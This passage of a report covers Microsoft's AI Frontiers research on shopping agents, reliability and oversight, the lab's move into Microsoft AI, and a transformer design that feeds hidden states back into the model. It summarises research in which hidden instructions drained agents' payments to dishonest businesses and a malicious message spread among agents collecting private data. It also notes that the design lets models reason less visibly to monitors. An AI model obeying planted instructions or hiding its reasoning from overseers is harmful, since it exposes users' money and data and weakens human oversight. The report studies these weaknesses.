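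Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model and market, they chose it between 60% and 100% of the time, and they rarely chose the third offer. Businesses in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving what they sell. An agent like this might buy its user a valid ticket every time but regularly miss a better one.

Some businesses in the experiments used misleading claims or hidden instructions to attract customers' agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely, but GPT-4o and some small open models sometimes sent all their payments to the dishonest business. Bansal and colleagues concluded that agents should help people decide instead of replacing them, especially when the stakes are high. Their markets were simulated and the agents had no chance to learn from experience, so the exact numbers may not hold in real markets.

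The lab's later red-teaming, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses, suggests that good results in a market can be misleading. *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform where more than 100 agents acted for different people. A single malicious message passed from agent to agent, collecting private data at each step and drawing in agents that had no part in the original exchange. A few agents behaved in ways that limited the spread, but good defences remain an open problem.

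*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which Kamar co-wrote, reports that agents that bargained sensibly under normal conditions sometimes accepted a loss when the other side used arguments a person would find absurd. The researchers suspect that developers mostly train models to resist tricks that work on people. If so, human testers will also tend to miss models' weakness to absurd arguments.

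These findings matter for oversight because each person in a network sees only their own agent, and could check every message it sends without learning that the agent is part of a chain. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal the chain either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also warns that systems that are safe in simple settings can fail once many agents interact, and that such failures will probably become more prominent.

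### When could people stop supervising?

Kamar leaves open the possibility that agents could one day work without oversight. She said people must stay in charge "unless these systems reach almost a perfect performance level", but did not say how close to perfect they would have to be or who would decide.

A very high success rate would solve part of the problem. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on average can't score below 0.81 on the Princeton measure of consistent results, because it fails too rarely to be very inconsistent. But the number of failures also grows with use, and an agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time would still make about a thousand mistakes in a million ticket purchases.

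The severity of those mistakes matters too. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could make an agent look dependable even if 1% of its actions are catastrophic. An "almost perfect" agent could therefore be good enough to book cinema tickets but far too unreliable to move a company's money.

The Magentic-UI paper goes further than Kamar did in the interview, arguing that people will remain essential even when agents are more reliable, because they need to keep control over their own lives, settle unforeseen ambiguities and help agents adapt to a changing world. If two trains cost the same but one leaves earlier, for example, there may be no correct choice until the traveller makes it. The two positions are compatible if Kamar meant only that people could stop checking for errors but would still make the decisions that depend on what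 they want.

Someone still has to decide when to stop checking. Developers know their systems best but have a commercial reason to declare them ready, while users may trust an agent after a few successes. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a trial, with stricter requirements for agents that act without human review. They compare this to certification in aviation. By their reasoning, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably could be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable working alone.

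That is a better basis for the decision than a general impression of maturity, but passing once would not be enough. A model update could undo the result, as Eureka showed, and so could deploying the agent alongside agents it had not been tested with. The organisation would have to repeat the tests after each change and keep people supervising the agent until it had the new results.

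## The move into Microsoft AI and the dispute over research

The lab published Echoverse in July 2026, and by early September Microsoft had moved the lab from MSR to Microsoft AI (MAI). Microsoft Research announced the move on the lab's web page on 14 September and promised that the lab would continue its research on agents and models in MAI. Langford published his post declaring that AI Frontiers was over on 6 November. He had already left Microsoft by then, so he spent at most about two months in MAI.

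MSR had also recently changed heads, with Igor Tsyganskiy replacing Peter Lee, GeekWire reported. Around the start of October, Lee announced that he was leaving Microsoft, according to *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky* (Stiffler, 2026). Neither change explains why Microsoft moved the lab. The only reason given on the lab's page is that MAI was "a natural fit".

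### What Microsoft AI is for

Microsoft formed MAI in March 2024, under Mustafa Suleyman, to work on its Copilot assistant and other consumer AI. Suleyman and his chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, had both come from the start-up Inflection AI. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*, report that Microsoft's deal with OpenAI at first barred the company from doing its own research on artificial general intelligence and capped the size of the models it could train. After the companies renegotiated, Suleyman launched a Superintelligence Team in November 2025. Simonyan and other core researchers would shift their focus to it, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025).

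The team's goal is "humanist superintelligence", which Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. It would usually focus on particular problems or subjects, and would operate within limits rather than with a high degree of autonomy. Suleyman also defines it as AI "designed to remain controllable". *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Suleyman was willing to give up some capability for this and called accelerating at all costs "a crazy suicide mission".

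Microsoft Research based its claim of a "natural fit" on this goal and on MAI's interest in real problems. The lab's stated aims overlap with MAI's, since the lab had also worked on specialised models and human oversight. However, the lab looked forward to "autonomous agents" on its page, while MAI said it wanted to limit autonomy. The dispute that followed was about how to build AI, which the two organisations could disagree on even where their aims matched.

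### Langford's case against Microsoft AI

Langford starts by accepting much of the case for scaling, which means improving models by using more computing power, data and parameters. He writes that bigger models make better predictions, and that a business can forecast the returns from scaling far more easily than those from research.

He then argues that the returns from research are also real and large. His example is the Full Bandwidth Transformer, a new design for language models that he helped develop. He cites experiments by ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, which suggest that a variant of the design might perform as well as an ordinary model twice its size. If so, a company could get the same capability for about half the cost of training and running a model. The AI industry's investments are approaching a trillion dollars, so the savings could be enormous.

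His criticism of MAI also depends on his claim that the core philosophy of its leaders from Inflection is "scaling, and aggressively not research". He writes that the main work in an organisation that only scales is collecting, making and refining data, which was far from what he and his colleagues did. He could not get people at MAI to use his innovations or even consider them seriously. He thought the innovations would have even less chance if he went back to MSR, so he left Microsoft. He also feared that researchers at MSR could no longer count on good work being rewarded, since Microsoft had moved the lab without its consent despite its good work.

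Langford gives predictability too little weight in this argument. Suppose a company can spend the same money on a larger training run that is certain to improve its model by 10%, or on ten research ideas that each have a one in ten chance of improving it by 30%. The research has the higher expected return, but there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of the ideas works. A company that needs a better model soon could sensibly choose the larger run. Langford calls an exclusive focus on scaling "understandable" for this kind of reason, but thinks giving up research altogether is short-sighted.

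### How the Full Bandwidth Transformer works

Langford's example comes from *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which is a good test of his claim about research. The paper describes an attempt to remove a bottleneck in how language models generate text. Xi Wang and Ziyang Cai did the work as interns at AI Frontiers, and Langford was a co-author.

A transformer, the standard design for language models, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each step runs through a stack of layers from bottom to top. In the paper's model, the result at the top is a list of 1,536 numbers called the hidden state. The model uses the hidden state to choose one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000, and only that token goes back to the bottom for the next step. The choice carries at most about 17 bits of information (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6), far less than the hidden state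 can hold.

For example, a model might need to work out how many pencils are left when someone has three boxes of 12 and gives away seven. Its upper layers may already have found that the boxes hold 36 pencils, but if the next word is "so", the model passes only "so" back to its bottom layers. The model stores some of its earlier work, but each layer can read only what lower layers produced, so the bottom layers can't use the 36 until the model writes it down.

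The full-bandwidth transformer sends the hidden state back together with the token. The input to the next step is

u = (W₁h) ⊙ σ(W₂e)

where h is the previous hidden state, e is the list of numbers that represents the chosen token, and W₁ and W₂ are grids of numbers learned in training. The function σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists item by item. In effect, the token controls how much of each part of the hidden state gets through.

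This feedback slowed text generation by only about 2% in one test, but it makes training harder. A standard transformer trains quickly because it can process every position in a text at once. With feedback, each position needs the result from the position before it. Wang and colleagues approximate this by running the whole text through the model two or three times, each time using the hidden states from the previous run, shifted by one position.

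The extra runs take a lot of compute, so in the larger experiments the researchers added them only for the last quarter of training. They found a workable schedule partly by trial and error. One schedule was stable when they trained on 200 billion tokens but unstable at 400 billion, and they fixed the instability by using three runs throughout the last quarter.

### What the results support

The table compares models with 1 billion parameters after further training to follow instructions. The column headings give the number of tokens in the original training text. Training compute counts each extra run over a token as another token. The full-bandwidth models read each question twice before answering. For the coding scores, models had three attempts.

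| | Standard, 200bn | Full-bandwidth, 200bn | Standard, 400bn | Full-bandwidth, 400bn | Standard, 1,000bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (bn tokens) | 200 | 256 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 62.9% | 67.6% | 68.4% | 73.1% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 42.4% | 45.6% | 46.4% | 48.8% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 37.2% | 45.9% | 44.9% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| MBPP (coding) | 38.6% | 41.2% | 40.3% | 42.3% | 41.9% |

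Overall, full-bandwidth models roughly match standard ones trained on about 50% more tokens. Some comparisons in the table show a larger advantage. The full-bandwidth model trained on 200 billion tokens did about as well as the standard model trained on 400 billion, with roughly a third less training compute. The comparison with the model trained on 1,000 billion tokens is less exact, because the researchers trained that model with larger batches of text.

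These results support Langford's claim that research can save a lot of money, but not his estimate that it could halve costs. Wang and colleagues compared models of the same size, so they did not test whether their design could replace a model twice as large. They also tested no model above 1 billion parameters, a quarter of the size of the smallest Fara1.5. They expect larger models to benefit more, but MAI would have needed an expensive test to confirm this. A cautious company could have held off on adopting the design without being hostile to research.

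The design also has a safety drawback. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people check for signs of trouble. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design lets a model do more of its reasoning without putting it into words, which makes monitoring harder. That could work against the human oversight Kamar wanted.

Other researchers are working on the same bottleneck. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) uses an existing model to calculate the feedback in advance, so that the new model can still train on every position at once. Wang and colleagues list several more attempts and say that it is unclear which will work best at large scale. The competition suggests that the idea is promising, but it also means that MAI could later adopt a version it did not develop.

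The New York researchers had two other projects of this kind. Next Latent trains a model to predict its own next hidden state as well as the next token. Observations from that work led to the Full Bandwidth Transformer. Dion3 is an improved version of Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Langford mentions them only briefly, and neither project was mainly about agents.

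### Research also needs computing power

There is wider evidence that research is worth funding. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. But he also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His statement about algorithmic progress doesn't show which kind of research a company should fund, because such progress can include many small improvements to training as well as new designs like Langford's.

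Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains why the choice between research and computing power is partly a false one. Researchers without computing power can't find out which of their ideas work, and computing power is of little use without ideas to test. He uses a simple model in which

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

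Doubling only the computing power raises the rate of progress by about 37%, doubling only the labour raises it by about 46%, and doubling both doubles it. The exact exponents are uncertain, but the general point applies to AI Frontiers, which was often short of computing power. MAI was much larger and planned to build enormous models, so a merger could have let the lab's researchers test their ideas on bigger models. Langford accepts that combining the two organisations could make sense "on the surface", since each was ahead of the other in some areas.

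### Is Microsoft AI against research?

Microsoft's own statements give some support to Langford's description of MAI. In March 2026 chief executive Satya Nadella reorganised the company's Copilot teams so that Suleyman could concentrate on superintelligence. In their messages to staff, *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, both men stressed the company's own models. Suleyman wrote that his mission required building "frontier models, at scale" and that everything else followed from this. But Nadella also wanted lower costs and "the next set of research breakthroughs", so the official plan went beyond scaling.

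Ali Farhadi's interview with GeekWire in late August, shortly before the reorganisation, is harder to reconcile with Langford's account. Farhadi, who headed the Superintelligence Team by then, had come from the Allen Institute for AI, which is known for open-source models, and not from Inflection. He expected AI companies to compete on cost, reliability, specialisation and deployment at scale, rather than simply by building larger models. He said that using a narrower model is "just a no-brainer" when it can match a bigger one for a fraction of the cost. His team was working with the Mayo Clinic on a healthcare model based on the clinic's data.

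That is close to Kamar's argument for small models, and it contradicts the idea that everyone in charge at MAI cared only about size. But it doesn't fully answer Langford, because a company can build cheap, specialised models by collecting better data and adapting models it already has, without trying new designs. Farhadi also said that his team had a long list of things it believed it should do, but had put off many of them to focus on its main mission. Work on an unproven design could easily be postponed too, and to the researchers behind it, that might look much like hostility to research.

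If MAI did refuse to consider the Full Bandwidth Transformer, the decision fits poorly with its stated interest in lower costs. But the only account is Langford's, and he was a party to the dispute and was defending his own work. He doesn't say whom he asked, what he proposed or why they turned him down. He also writes that there was "plenty of evidence" that MAI did not really want the lab, but gives none. His account is good evidence that he found MAI a poor place for his research, but weaker evidence of what its leaders believe.

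MAI may also have suited the lab's agent researchers, whose work was important to Microsoft's products, better than it suited Langford's group. Openness could become a problem for both groups. Microsoft Research lists publishing and open source among the lab's commitments, and anyone can download Fara1.5. Microsoft had not released its frontier models for download. Farhadi did not rule out open models, but GeekWire saw no sign of any in the near term.

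Langford's "over" and Microsoft Research's promise to continue could both be partly right. EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026) points out that Langford doesn't specify whether he means the group he helped to organise or the whole lab. The original arrangement inside MSR had certainly ended. Whether the research survives depends on what the remaining staff can do at MAI, and two months was too short to tell.

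### Where this leaves Kamar

Little is known about Kamar's position. Langford writes that every other member of the lab's founding leadership team "seems to have come to a similar conclusion", but he doesn't name her or list the team's members. The phrase could mean they had left Microsoft, planned to leave, or only shared his view of MAI.

EconoTimes reported on 15 November that the lab's page still listed Kamar as corporate vice president and lab director. This is some evidence that she was still in her post, but organisations can be slow to update such pages. The title is more senior than the one on Microsoft Azure's *Ece Kamar posts*, an undated author page, where she is a Distinguished Scientist and the lab's managing director. As of early December 2026, she does not appear to have commented publicly on the reorganisation or announced a new job. Her earlier views on small models and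 human oversight don't show whether she supported the move.
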